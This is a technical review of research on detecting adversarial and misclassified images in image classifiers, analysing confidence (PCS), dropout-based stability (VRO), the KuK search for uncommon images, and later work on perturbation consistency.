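For benign images, the mean VRO is also the error rate of the dropout runs, because the original label is correct by definition and any run that disagrees with it is wrong. On LeNet-5, the dropout runs got 31% of the digits wrong on average, although the ordinary network got all of them right. By the bound VRO ≤ 2(1 − p), the dropout runs gave the correct digit an average probability of at most 0.844, while the ordinary run gave it at least 0.99. Dropout evidently disrupted this small network a good deal. A high dropout rate could be the reason, but the paper does not state the rates.

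Dropout disrupts some networks more than others, so a given VRO does not mean the same thing on all of them. Adversarial images from DeepHunter have a mean VRO of 0.352 on NIN, which is close to the mean of 0.337 for benign images on MobileNet.

The high and variable benign VRO on MobileNet also explains much of the drop in AUROC there. If a measure follows a normal distribution in both groups, with means m₁ and m₂ and variances v₁ and v₂, then

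AUROC = Φ( |m₁ − m₂| / √(v₁ + v₂) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For DeepFool on MobileNet, the published means and variances give 0.78 for VRO and 0.79 for PCS, close to the measured 0.7747 and 0.7936. The gap between the mean VROs is 0.259 there, but it is 0.778 on ResNet-20, where benign VRO also has a variance of 0.023 instead of 0.062.

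### Why VRO separates better than VR

On the three smaller networks, comparing the dropout runs with the original label instead of with their most common label raises the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.12. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to cases where the original label is wrong but the dropout runs are right.

The means suggest that cases close to this one were common. On ResNet-20, C&W images have a mean VRO of 0.869, so on average only 13% of the runs returned the label the attack had produced. If dropout only moved the boundary randomly to either side of the image, one would expect about half of the runs to return it. The attack worked against one particular setting of the weights and mostly stopped working when dropout changed them.

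If the runs that did not return the attack's label all returned the same other class, VR is low and does not detect the attack. That class is probably the true one in most cases, because the attack changes the image so little, but the study does not report which classes the runs returned.

On MobileNet, VRO's advantage over VR is at most 0.024. One possible reason is the number of classes. If the dropout runs are spread over many of the thousand classes instead of concentrated in one, no label is common, and VR is nearly as high as VRO. Another possible reason is that the attack's label more often remained the most common one under dropout. The published averages are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

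### Where an attack stops

On the attacked images, the mean PCS is below 0.1 in 14 of the 16 combinations of classifier and attack. Zhang and colleagues explain that such attacks typically stop just past the boundary, where PCS must be near zero regardless of the image's other properties. The near-perfect AUROC for PCS therefore largely results from how the researchers made the adversarial examples.

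Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *An Efficient and Margin-Approaching Zero-Confidence Adversarial Attack*, distinguish two kinds of attack. A zero-confidence attack looks for the smallest change that alters the label, so its results lie almost on the decision boundary. They count DeepFool, C&W and FGSM among these. A fixed-perturbation attack makes a wrong label as likely as possible within a given amount of change, so the attacker has no reason to stop at the boundary.

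BIM can work either way, depending on how the software runs it. The researchers ran all four attacks with the default settings of Foolbox, a Python library. In *Foolbox*, Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017) explain that they built the library to compare how robust classifiers are, and that the best measure of this is the smallest change that fools each one. Its attacks therefore adjust their own settings to keep the change small. Keeping it small is sensible for measuring robustness, but it produces the adversarial examples that are easiest to recognise by their low PCS.

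The defaults listed in Foolbox's documentation, *Gradient-based attacks*, seem to explain some of the differences between attacks. This is not certain, because Zhang and colleagues do not say which version of the library they used.

- BIM stops each run as soon as the label changes, then repeats the search with different limits on the change, using up to 20 rounds of binary search to find the smallest limit that works. Its images have a mean PCS of 0.002 to 0.018.
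- FGSM tries 1,000 sizes in increasing order and takes the first that changes the label, so it can overshoot by up to one increment. Its mean PCS is higher than BIM's on every network except LeNet-5.
- DeepFool has no such search among its listed settings. Its estimate of the distance to the boundary is exact only for a linear network, so a step can carry the image well past the boundary.

Overshooting would explain why DeepFool has a mean PCS of 0.415 on MobileNet, by far the highest for any attack. PCS also has its lowest AUROC there.

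In C&W a single setting controls where the attack stops. In the version that aims for a chosen class c, the term that pushes the label to change is

max( largest other logit − z_c, −K )

While the chosen class is behind, the term is positive, and the search reduces it by raising z_c. Once the logit margin in favour of c reaches K, the term cannot fall any further and the search only makes the change smaller. PCS and the logit margin m are related by

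PCS = (p₁ + p₂) · tanh(m/2)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two largest probabilities. If these two classes have nearly all the probability, a margin of 0 gives a PCS of 0, a margin of 1 gives 0.46, and a margin of 5 gives 0.99. In the Foolbox documentation K has the name "confidence" and a default of 0. Changing that one number to 5 would have moved the C&W images from one end of the PCS scale to the other, at the cost of a larger change to each picture.

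In *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019) made 1,000 adversarial images against ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, using 100 steps of either BIM or C&W with K set to 40. The top-class probability rose to almost 100% after a few steps, but the logits kept rising. In one example, an unaltered photograph of an arctic fox had a top-class probability of 0.99 and a largest logit of about 20. The network labelled three attacked versions "radio", each with a probability of 1, but their largest logits were about 100, 500 and 4,000.

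When the top-class probability is 1, PCS is also 1. A check that treats low PCS as a sign of attack would rate these images as safer than most ordinary ones, and its AUROC would be close to 0 instead of 1. Yet the attacks include BIM and C&W, on which PCS scored 0.968 or more in the 2020 study. Knowing which attack was used reveals little about the images a detector will receive unless one also knows the stopping rule.

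Ozbulak and colleagues propose detecting such images by their logits, which can be far larger than those of any natural image. They acknowledge that an attacker who knows about the check can cap the logits. An image with capped logits could still have a PCS close to 1, as the unaltered arctic fox image did.

An attacker can also hold confidence at a moderate level. Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018), in *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, raised the logits of two wrong classes together, so that they competed only with each other. The top-class probability stayed at about 0.6 throughout the optimisation, while the images became steadily better at fooling a second network that the attack had not used. If the second class has the remaining probability, PCS is about 0.2. The images are near the boundary between the two wrong classes, and the true class is far behind both, but the low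 PCS makes them look like images that have barely changed label.

The 2020 study also contains evidence that the stopping point matters. DeepHunter and TensorFuzz lower the probability of the true class abruptly. Zhang and colleagues note that a single mutation can take it from 0.99 to 0.10, which leaves the image well past the boundary. On ResNet-20, the mean PCS is 0.39 to 0.57 for these tools and 0.005 to 0.096 for the attacks, while the mean VRO is 0.39 to 0.46 for the tools and 0.83 to 0.87 for the attacks. So VRO also looks more benign when the image is further past the boundary, even though it does not measure that distance directly.

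The comparison is confounded because random mutation changes images differently than an attack does, and DeepHunter may also shift or rotate them. Running the same attack with several stopping points and tracking both numbers would have been more informative. Ozbulak and colleagues did not use dropout, so their experiments do not show what happens to VRO on images with a PCS of 1.

Later studies have tested confidence against attacks that are not limited to the boundary. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that MSP was a less stable signal than the paper's own detector. Its tests include PGD, a version of BIM that usually starts from a random point. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* found that stability under mild image changes added information beyond confidence on adversarial inputs.

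### Natural errors

The benign group leaves out images that the classifier gets wrong, which on CIFAR-10 are 11.8% of the test images for NIN and 13.1% for ResNet-20. For MobileNet, it leaves out at least 12.9% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, because for that share of photographs the true class is not among the classifier's top five choices. A detector in use would receive all of these images, and a classifier is often unsure about the ones it gets wrong.

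Their effect on the AUROC is easy to calculate once one knows how they rank. For a clean group in which a share e of the images are errors,

AUROC = (1 − e) · A_correct + e · A_error

where A_correct and A_error are the AUROCs for attacked images against correctly classified images and against natural errors. Take PCS on ResNet-20 with C&W, where A_correct is 0.9988 and e is 0.131. If natural errors were indistinguishable from attacked images, A_error would be 0.5 and the overall AUROC would fall to 0.93. For VRO it would fall from 0.98 to 0.92.

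In this study the loss for PCS would probably be smaller. The C&W images have a mean PCS of 0.016, and there is no special reason to expect natural errors, the images that the classifier gets wrong without any attack, to lie so close to the boundary. A cut-off of 0.1 would flag nearly all the C&W images and leave many natural errors unflagged. But this cut-off works only against an attacker who stops at the boundary. To catch attacked images with a PCS of around 0.5, like many of those from the testing tools, the cut-off would have to be much higher, and it would then flag many more natural errors.

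Those extra alarms, which flag natural errors, would be useful to someone who wants a human to check doubtful labels, but not to someone looking for attacks. If 1% of the images that reach ResNet-20 were attacked, there would be about 13 natural errors for every attacked image.

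## Sorting images into four categories and filling the empty ones

Zhang and colleagues used PCS and VRO together to sort images into four categories. The group means had suggested that benign images are usually HL (high PCS, low VRO) and adversarial images usually LH (low PCS, high VRO). This pattern left out four kinds of image: HH images (high on both measures), LL images (low on both), benign LH images and adversarial HL images. The researchers wrote a program to generate these images and then ran existing defences on them.

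The study calls such images uncommon, meaning that earlier tools rarely produced them. A footnote adds that they could occur widely in the real world, but the study does not measure how often they do.

### Where the cut-offs come from

The researchers read all four cut-offs off the group means:

- PCS is high above 0.7, because the lowest benign mean is 0.788, on MobileNet.
- PCS is low below 0.3. Most attacks have a mean below 0.1, but DeepFool on MobileNet has 0.415, so 0.3 is a compromise.
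- VRO is low below 0.4, because the highest benign mean is 0.337.
- VRO is high above 0.6, because every attack has a mean above that except DeepFool on MobileNet, at 0.596.

An image with a PCS between 0.3 and 0.7, or a VRO between 0.4 and 0.6, belongs to no category. On a square plot of PCS against VRO, the four categories are rectangles in the corners that together cover 48% of the area.

The band is useful because VRO contains random error. If the predictions for an image differ from the original label 40% of the time in the long run, its VRO over 50 runs has a standard error of about 0.07. The measured VRO can easily fall on either side of 0.4, but it would have to be off by almost three standard errors to count as high. So images near a cut-off may move in and out of a category, but they will rarely switch from low to high.

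The bigger problem is that a group mean is a poor guide to single images. Zhang and colleagues justify the 0.7 cut-off by saying that all the high PCS values of benign images are above it, but each of those values is an average over 9,000 images. On MobileNet, benign PCS has a standard deviation of about 0.29, which puts the cut-off less than a third of a standard deviation below the mean. At least 9% of the benign images must therefore have a PCS below 0.7, and the true share could be much larger. Benign VRO on MobileNet has a standard deviation of about 0.25. If it were normally distributed, about 40% of the benign photographs would be above 0.4 and about 15% above 0.6. Many unaltered photographs that MobileNet labels correctly would then fall outside HL.

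The researchers assign the images from DeepHunter and TensorFuzz to LH, but on average these images do not meet the PCS cut-off for LH. Their 12 mean PCS values range from 0.384 to 0.659, so all 12 are in the unassigned band.

Many of these images must also have a high PCS. Since PCS never exceeds 1, its square is at most 0.7 times PCS for images up to 0.7, and at most PCS itself for the others. Averaging over a group with mean m and variance v gives

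share of images with PCS above 0.7 ≥ (v + m² − 0.7m) / 0.3

For the images that the existing tool DeepHunter found on MobileNet with neuron coverage, m is 0.659 and v is 0.119, so at least 30% of them, or more than 6,000 adversarial images, have high PCS. That makes it hard to maintain that earlier tools largely missed confident errors. The paper does not give the VRO of these high-PCS images separately, so one can't tell how many are HL, HH or in the unassigned VRO band.

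### A genetic search from benign seeds

The program is called KuK, for "to Know the UnKnown". It uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate solutions, combines the better ones and adds random changes. For each classifier, the researchers took 200 benign images as seeds and ran a separate search from each seed for each missing kind of image:

1. Make 100 copies of the seed and add random noise to each. No pixel may move more than 0.3 from its original value.
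2. Compute PCS and VRO for every copy. Stop if one of them meets the target.
3. Otherwise score the copies by how close they are to the target. Draw two random groups, take the best copy from each, swap some of their pixels at random and add a little more noise.
4. Build a new population in this way and go back to step 2, for at most 50 rounds.

PCS and VRO tend to move in opposite directions, so a search that simply pushed on both at once might get stuck. KuK works on them in stages instead. For LL, it first favours copies with lower PCS until at least one is below 0.3. From then on, a copy scores

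(1 if PCS is below 0.3, otherwise 0) − VRO

VRO is between 0 and 1, so a copy's score is between 0 and 1 if it has reached low PCS and between −1 and 0 if it has not. The search can therefore lower VRO without losing its progress on PCS. The search for HH uses the same scoring with the signs reversed.

KuK generates adversarial HL images in three stages. It first lowers PCS until a copy changes label, as an ordinary attack does. It then raises PCS again while favouring copies that still have the wrong label. Finally, it lowers VRO. The last two stages move the image well past the decision boundary, whereas the four attacks in the study mostly stopped at it.

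KuK treats the seed's label as the correct label for every copy. A copy counts as benign if the classifier still returns that label, however much noise the copy contains, and as adversarial if the classifier returns a different one.

### What the search found

The table gives the number of images that met each target. For LL and HH, KuK accepted either benign or adversarial images.

| Kind of image | LeNet-5 | NIN | ResNet-20 | MobileNet |
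|---|---|---|---|---|
| LL, benign | 124 | 176 | 168 | 83 |
| LL, adversarial | 18 | 22 | 32 | 5 |
| HH, benign | 130 | 10 | 11 | 70 |
| HH, adversarial | 46 | 184 | 181 | 11 |
| LH, benign | 172 | 58 | 67 | 152 |
| HL, adversarial | 1 | 165 | 93 | 74 |
| Total | 491 | 615 | 552 | 395 |

So all the missing kinds exist, at least among noisy images, though KuK found only one adversarial HL image for LeNet-5. Zhang and colleagues say in the text the HH search succeeded for all 200 seeds on ResNet-20, but the counts in their table add up to 192.

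About 88% of the LL images are benign. The researchers take this as a sign that low VRO characterises benign images better than high PCS does, but the way the search works offers a simpler explanation. The search starts from a benign image with a clear lead for the true class and reduces that lead until PCS is below 0.3. The true class is usually still slightly ahead then, and the LL target doesn't require the label to change. A search that started from misclassified images might well have found mostly adversarial LL images.

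The counts also vary with how strongly dropout disturbs each network. On LeNet-5 and MobileNet, where KuK found many benign HH and benign LH images, the mean VRO of unaltered benign images is already above 0.3, so KuK has to raise it less to reach 0.6. On NIN and ResNet-20, the benign mean is below 0.1, and KuK found few benign images with high VRO and more adversarial images with low VRO than on the other two networks. This suggests that the counts depend partly on the dropout settings, but four networks are too few to establish it.

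Chance may have helped too. VRO varies slightly with each new set of dropout patterns, and KuK stops as soon as one copy out of 100 meets the target. Suppose all 100 copies had a long-run disagreement rate of 0.5. With 50 runs each, about six would have a VRO below 0.4 by chance, and KuK would count one of them as a success. Chance seems especially likely to have affected the 172 benign LH images on LeNet-5, whose mean VRO is 0.609. With 50 runs, VRO moves in steps of 0.02, so most of these images must be at the 0.6 cut-off or within one step of it. Many would probably fall below 0.6 on a second measurement, which the researchers do not report making.

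Zhang and colleagues argue that their choice of cut-offs hardly matters, because the images KuK found resemble the natural groups. This holds for high PCS on the three smaller networks, where the HH and HL images average at least 0.9, but not for VRO on LeNet-5, where raising the cut-off from 0.6 to 0.65 would remove most of the benign LH images.

### How the two measures can disagree

PCS describes the unaltered network and VRO describes its altered copies, so the network can be confident in its answer on an HH image even though most of the copies give a different answer.

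A small constructed network with two classes shows how an image can have both a high PCS and a high VRO. The logit margin in favour of the original label is 9 − 4 = 5, which gives a PCS of 0.99 in the ordinary run. The 9 comes from a feature that reaches the output through two units in a row, and the −4 is a constant that dropout does not affect. If dropout switches off each unit with probability 0.5, the feature gets through only when both units survive, which happens in a quarter of the runs. In the other runs the margin is −4 and the other class wins, so VRO is 0.75 and the image is HH. Dropout software usually scales up the surviving units to make up for the missing ones, but here that only increases the margin in runs that already return the original label.

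Reversing the signs gives an LL image. If the constant is 4 and the feature contributes −3.9, the margin is 0.1 and PCS is 0.05. The feature is missing in three quarters of the runs, and the original label wins those easily. In the remaining quarter the margin is still 0.1, so the original label wins there too and VRO is 0. If the software scales up the surviving units, the other class wins that quarter and VRO is 0.25, which is still low.

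Real networks spread the evidence over many more units, but KuK's images show the same kind of disagreement. The adversarial HH images on NIN have a mean PCS of 0.922 and a mean VRO of 0.910. The ordinary run therefore gave its label an average probability of at least 0.92, while the dropout runs gave that label an average of at most 0.55, by the bound VRO ≤ 2(1 − p). For the benign LL images on NIN, the top two classes are almost tied in the ordinary run (mean PCS 0.065), yet about 90% of the dropout runs return the original label. If dropout shifted the decision boundary randomly, one would expect the runs to return that label only about half the time, so dropout must shift the boundary mostly in one direction around these images.

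### Existing defences on the uncommon images

Zhang and colleagues then tried seven published defences. Two of them classify an image as clean or attacked by looking at the network:

- The activation classifier is a second model that learns to tell clean from attacked images, here from the logits.
- The mutation-based detector makes many slightly damaged copies of the network and counts how often the label changes.

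Feature squeezing compares the classifier's predictions for an image and a simplified version of it, such as one with fewer colours. Defensive distillation and label smoothing retrain the classifier on targets that give the true class a probability below 1. Input transformations and pixel deflection alter the image before it reaches the classifier, to try to destroy the attack.

Each cell gives the percentage of images that a defence handled correctly, first for common images and then for uncommon ones. The common set had 9,000 benign and 9,000 attacked images, and the uncommon set was KuK's output.

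| Defence | NIN | ResNet-20 | LeNet-5 | MobileNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation classifier | 94.4 / 25.5 | 95.8 / 15.9 | 98.6 / 30.3 | – |
| Mutation-based detector | 97.5 / 5.5 | 98.5 / 10.1 | 97.0 / 39.0 | 86.5 / 54.9 |
| Feature squeezing | 90.5 / 66.3 | 88.1 / 63.7 | 97.3 / 32.7 | – |
| Defensive distillation | 93.0 / 78.6 | 91.3 / 77.3 | 98.5 / 96.3 | – |
| Label smoothing | 93.6 / 76.2 | 92.1 / 74.8 | 98.1 / 93.4 | – |
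| Input transformations | – | – | – | 70.2 / 66.0 |
| Pixel deflection | – | – | – | 78.2 / 68.8 |

The study's best-known result is that the mutation-based detector's success rate on NIN falls from 97.5% on common images to 5.5% on uncommon ones. The researchers misstate this result in the paper's introduction, where they write that uncommon images bypass the detector 97.5% of the time and common images 5.5% of the time. The correct bypass rates are 94.5% for uncommon images and 2.5% for common ones.

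The activation classifier and the mutation-based detector lost 70 percentage points on average, and the other defences lost 18. The researchers point out that distillation and label smoothing produce a new network, but KuK made its images for the old one. Some images that are uncommon for the old network are common for the new one.

The uncommon sets also differ greatly in their mix of benign and adversarial images, so the percentages are hard to compare across networks. On LeNet-5, 426 of the 491 images are benign. When the researchers used only the adversarial ones, distillation's result fell from 96.3% to 90.8% and label smoothing's from 93.4% to 79.9%. On MobileNet, 77% of the uncommon images are benign, so a detector that labelled every image benign would have a higher success rate than any of the three defences in the table.

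KuK selected these images because they break the usual pattern, so a rule based on PCS and a rule based on VRO are both wrong on benign LH and adversarial HL images. The low percentages show which signals a detector relies on, but not how often it would fail in use.

### What the mutation-based detector responds to

Zhang and colleagues attribute the mutation-based detector's fall to its similarity to VRO. *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2018) defines the label change rate as the share of altered networks whose label differs from the original. VRO uses the same formula and differs only in altering the network by dropout instead of mutation.

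This explanation can be checked against the counts. Suppose a detector labels an image adversarial if its VRO is high and benign otherwise. On NIN, it would correctly label only the 176 benign LL images and the 184 adversarial HH images, or 360 out of 615 (58.5%). A detector that labels an image adversarial if its PCS is low would correctly label only the 22 adversarial LL images and the 10 benign HH images, or 32 out of 615 (5.2%), close to the 5.5% that the researchers measured.

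| Network | Following VRO alone | Following PCS alone | Mutation-based detector | Activation classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIN | 58.5% | 5.2% | 5.5% | 25.5% |
| ResNet-20 | 63.2% | 7.8% | 10.1% | 15.9% |
| LeNet-5 | 34.6% | 30.1% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| MobileNet | 23.8% | 19.0% | 54.9% | – |

On NIN and ResNet-20, the mutation-based detector behaves much like PCS and nothing like VRO. A different VRO cut-off would not explain this result. Any cut-off of 0.6 or less catches all the adversarial HH images, and any cut-off of 0.4 or more passes all the benign LL images, so a detector that followed VRO on NIN would be right about at least 176 images (29%) at any cut-off. The actual detector was right about only 34, so it must have missed at least 150 of the 184 adversarial HH images and raised false alarms on at least 142 of the 176 benign LL images.

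The LeNet-5 results cannot answer the question, because the two rules would do about equally well on that model. On MobileNet, the detector did far better than either rule, and neither explanation accounts for that difference.

The way Wang and colleagues build their mutants helps explain the results on NIN and ResNet-20. One of their methods picks units at random, 0.3% to 0.7% of them on CIFAR-10, and reverses the sign of their weights. They discard every mutant with less than 90% of the original network's accuracy, so that the decision boundary does not move too far. Such mild changes should flip the label mainly on images already near the boundary, where PCS is also low. Wang and colleagues explain the detector's success on ordinary attacks in the same way, assuming that most attacks leave the image near the boundary.

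Dropout can disrupt a network much more than mutation does. In the study by Wang and colleagues, correctly labelled digits changed label in 1.3% to 3.9% of the sign-reversed mutants of a LeNet network. In the 2020 study, benign digits changed label in 31% of the dropout runs on LeNet-5. Two measures with the same formula can therefore respond to different things if one alters the network much more than the other.

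Wang and colleagues set the alarm threshold from the label change rate of correctly labelled images. On CIFAR-10, with 0.5% of the units reversed, these images changed label in 5% of the mutants, and the lowest threshold was about 6%. Attacked images changed label in 22% to 48% of the mutants, depending on the attack. Natural photographs that the network misclassified changed label in 32% of the mutants, compared with 28% for FGSM images. Wang and colleagues count these natural errors as adversarial, so their detector is not meant to distinguish attacks from ordinary mistakes.

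*Evaluating the Robustness of Test Selection Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea behind KuK to test selection, which picks out the images a classifier probably gets wrong so that people need to label only those. The researchers, some of whom had worked on KuK, again used a genetic search. They generated images that the classifier labelled correctly but with high uncertainty, and images that it labelled wrongly but with confidence. All eight selection methods, including one based on MSP and one based on VR, did worse when the researchers added such images to the test set. Effectiveness fell by 52% on average with the uncertain correct images and by 40% with the confident errors. The journal version, *Assessing the robustness of test selection methods for deep neural networks* (2025), reports the same two weaknesses.

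Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) show in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* that confidence estimates can become unreliable while a classifier's accuracy stays the same.

### Whether the images kept their meaning

All of KuK's counts rely on the assumption that a noisy copy still shows what the seed showed. Zhang and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.3 but did not give the scale. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a medium grey pixel could become anything from fairly dark to fairly bright, and the limit would be about ten times the 8/255 (0.03) common in work on colour photographs. For FGSM, Wang and colleagues used 0.35 on MNIST and 0.03 on CIFAR-10, so 0.3 is unremarkable for handwritten digits but very large for small photographs. Digits tolerate more noise because they are nearly black and white.

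The limit is a maximum, and KuK may have stopped well before reaching it on many images. The researchers also left out shifts and rotations, because swapping pixels between shifted copies could produce pictures that people would not recognise. But they do not report asking anyone to look at the resulting images.

If noise has made a photograph of a cat unrecognisable, low confidence and unstable labels are the right response, so calling the image a benign LH example is misleading. If the altered picture now looks more like a dog, the classifier is right to call it a dog, and the supposed adversarial HL image has not been misclassified.

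Riccio and Tonella tested this assumption on five other generators in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022). They asked 220 people what the generated images depicted, with two people assessing each image. They counted an image as valid if both people assigned it to one of the classifier's classes, then checked whether it still had the seed's label.

KuK was not among the five, but DLFuzz is a reasonable comparison because it also adds noise to the pixels. DLFuzz's valid images kept the seed's label in 99% of cases on MNIST, but in only 50% on SVHN, a collection of house numbers cropped from photographs. In the other half, people saw a different digit from the one in the seed. SVHN images are small and in colour, like those in CIFAR-10, and have the same size. House numbers may be an unusually hard case, since neighbouring digits often appear in the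 same picture, and Riccio and Tonella used only seeds that showed a 5. Even so, their result makes it risky to assume that the labels of KuK's CIFAR-10 images are correct.

*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) includes the same kind of check. Several people assessed each generated image, and the study counted separately how many misclassified images were valid and how many of those still had the seed's label.

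## Whether stability adds anything to confidence: 201 evaluations

Zhang and colleagues kept VRO alongside PCS without testing whether the pair separates images better than PCS alone. Amit Kalita and Moirangthem Tiken Singh ran that kind of test on a measure similar to VRO in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, an October 2026 preprint. They slightly altered the image instead of the network and counted how often the label stayed the same. They then compared this count with ordinary confidence in 201 evaluations on clean images and in further tests on noisy and attacked ones.

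Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019) had already used this idea in *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*. They flipped each photograph left to right and measured how much the class probabilities changed. They argued that correct classifications stay consistent under such changes, while both natural and adversarial errors fluctuate. In their results, however, natural errors were harder to tell from correct classifications than attacked images were. To improve on this, they trained a small network on the logits of the original image and several transformed versions. Confidence can be computed from the original logits, so this detector's results don't separate the contribution of stability from that of confidence.

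### Six small changes to an image

Kalita and Singh alter each image in six ways, which they call operators:

- rotation by 2 degrees
- brightness multiplied by 1.1
- contrast multiplied by 1.1
- Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, on pixel values from 0 to 1
- a slight blur, which mixes each pixel with its immediate neighbours
- JPEG compression at quality 75

They run the classifier on the original and on the six altered versions, then compute three numbers. Label stability (LS) is the share of operators that leave the label as it was. Confidence deviation (CD) is the average change in MSP, ignoring its direction. The consistency score (CS) combines them with equal weight:

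CS = ½ · LS + ½ · (1 − CD)

Suppose an image has an MSP of 0.80. Its altered versions have MSPs of 0.82, 0.78, 0.75, 0.81, 0.60 and 0.55, and only the last has a different label. LS is then 5/6, or 0.83. The six absolute changes in MSP add up to 0.55, so their mean, CD, is 0.09, and CS is 0.87. CD alone can miss a label change, because the MSP stays the same if the classifier goes from "cat" with probability 0.8 to "dog" with probability 0.8.

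The operators are much milder than the noise in KuK's search, which could change a pixel's value by 0.3. To check that the operators don't change what an image shows, Kalita and Singh had a vision-language model name the contents of 360 altered photographs and 60 unaltered ones. It chose the original class for all 420. The check involved no people and did not include the retinal scans that the study also uses.

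How much an operator changes the pixel values is a poor predictor of how often it flips the label. On CIFAR-10, adjusting brightness changed pixel values about twice as much as JPEG compression did, but flipped 2.8% of the labels, compared with 21.7% for JPEG.

1 − LS has the same formula as VRO, the share of altered runs that disagree with the original label. A shared formula guarantees little, as the mutation-based detector showed. But any argument that uses only the logits before and after an alteration also applies to VRO, whatever caused the change. Measurements of how these six operators move the logits may not apply, because dropout could move them further or in other directions.

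### Why a flip needs a small margin

The preprint's central theorem is that an alteration can flip the label only if the logit margin is at most √2 times the size of the change in the logits. To prove this, let c be the original label, m the logit margin and j any other class.

1. Before the alteration, c leads j by at least m, because m is the lead over the runner-up and no other class is closer: z_c − z_j ≥ m.
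2. Suppose the alteration changes z_c by a and z_j by b. The label can flip to j only if j catches up, which means z_j + b ≥ z_c + a. Rearranged, b − a ≥ z_c − z_j, and so b − a ≥ m.
3. For any two numbers, (b − a)² = 2(a² + b²) − (a + b)². The last term is never negative, so b − a ≤ √2 · √(a² + b²).
4. The size d of the logit change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes over all classes. It includes a and b, so d ≥ √(a² + b²).

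Putting these together gives

m ≤ √2 · d

The constant √2 cannot be made smaller. With a margin of 4, lowering the first logit by 2 and raising the second by 2 produces a tie. That change has size √8, or about 2.83, and √2 times √8 is exactly 4.

The converse of the theorem is false, because adding 100 to every logit is a huge change that leaves every prediction the same. The inequality therefore identifies images whose predictions cannot flip under a change of a given size, but not those whose predictions will.

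The proof does not use the image, so it also holds for dropout. By the relation between PCS and margin given earlier, an image with a PCS of 0.922, the average for the adversarial HH images that KuK found on NIN, has a margin of at least 3.2. Every dropout run that disagreed with the original label must have changed the logits by at least 2.27. An image can therefore have both high PCS and high VRO only if dropout changes its logits by a large amount.

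Kalita and Singh also use the inequality to certify images as stable without altering them. On 1,000 separate images, they compute √2 · d for each operator and keep the largest value per image. They set a threshold that only about 5% of these values exceed, and certify a new image if its margin is above that threshold. If the new images come from the same distribution as the 1,000, the chance that an image is certified and one of the operators still flips it is at most 5%. In 84 runs, the highest observed rate was 0.3%.

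The guarantee applies to few images. On average 23.2% of images received a certificate, and for the convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 only 1.2% did. The guarantee also covers only these six operators, so a certified image may still be easy to attack.

### When stability is redundant

The margin is computed from the clean logits, so once those are known, LS and CD add only information about how the operators move the logits. Kalita and Singh prove that LS and CD are redundant for finding errors if, among images with the same clean logits, the operators move the logits of correctly and incorrectly classified images in the same way.

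To see why, suppose 100 images have identical logits and 60 are classified correctly. An operator flips the predicted labels of a fifth of each group, 12 correct images and 8 incorrect ones. The original label was right for 60% of the 20 flipped images and 60% of the other 80, so learning that an image's label flipped doesn't change the chance that the original was right. If the operator had instead flipped 6 of the correct images and 14 of the incorrect ones, learning of a flip would have lowered that chance from 60% to 30%.

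The theorem concerns the best score computable from the logits, which may not be MSP. If MSP uses the logits poorly, CS could beat it even where CS is redundant in this sense.

To test whether the condition holds, Kalita and Singh sorted the images in each of 84 runs into ten groups by margin. Within each group, they measured how well the average size of the logit change separated correct from incorrect predictions. The AUROC was 0.515, which they could not distinguish from chance, and LS reached 0.535. So among images with similar margins, the logits changed by similar amounts whether the classifier was right or wrong.

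The test included only groups with at least five errors. On an accurate classifier, the groups with the largest margins have fewer, so the result mostly describes images with small or moderate margins. The test also used the size of the logit change but not its direction, which determines whether a change of a given size causes a flip.

### Clean images

The 201 evaluations cover five groups of classifiers. A "frozen" network is one that was trained on ImageNet and given only a new output layer for the task. The convolutional and transformer groups used CIFAR-10, STL-10 (larger photographs in ten classes), Intel-Scene (landscapes and street scenes in six classes) and OCTMNIST (retinal scans in four classes). Each AUROC measures how well a score separates correct from incorrect predictions.

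| Classifiers | Runs | MSP | Logit margin | CS | LS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks | 48 | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Frozen vision transformers | 36 | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.921 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
| Mixed set of 13 networks | 39 | 0.865 | 0.870 | 0.778 | 0.704 |
| Ensembles of five output layers | 36 | 0.851 | – | 0.786 | 0.678 |

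CS trails MSP in every group. On the frozen convolutional networks the deficit is 0.057 (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.073), and CS is behind for all 16 combinations of network and dataset. CS beats MSP in 6 of 36 single runs for the transformers and 3 of 42 for the fully trained networks. The direction of the result hardly varies, but the evaluations are less independent than their number suggests, because the mixed set and the ensembles reuse architectures from the first two groups, and each setup counts three times, once per random seed.

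*Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2025) found the same order on the hundred-class CIFAR-100 dataset. MSP detected natural errors with an AUROC of 0.87 on a convolutional network and 0.90 on a transformer. Feature squeezing, which also relies on altered copies of the image, scored 0.85 and 0.86.

A weaker score can still be useful if it catches different errors, so Kalita and Singh also tested whether LS and CD add information that MSP lacks. Adding LS to a model that already used MSP and the margin raised its AUROC by 0.001, while adding both LS and CD lowered it by 0.001.

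A second measure would be most useful for predictions with an MSP of at least 0.90. There were about 600 of these per run, 15 of them wrong. On these predictions, LS was at chance, with an AUROC of 0.508, compared with 0.692 for CS and 0.773 for the margin. LS would score this close to 0.5 if nearly every image, including the misclassified ones, kept its label under all six operators.

If MSP is at least 0.90, the second class has at most 0.10, so PCS is at least 0.80. All these images are well above the cut-off for high PCS. With LS in place of VRO, most of them would be HL, including both errors and correct predictions. Only the margin still ranks such images fairly well.

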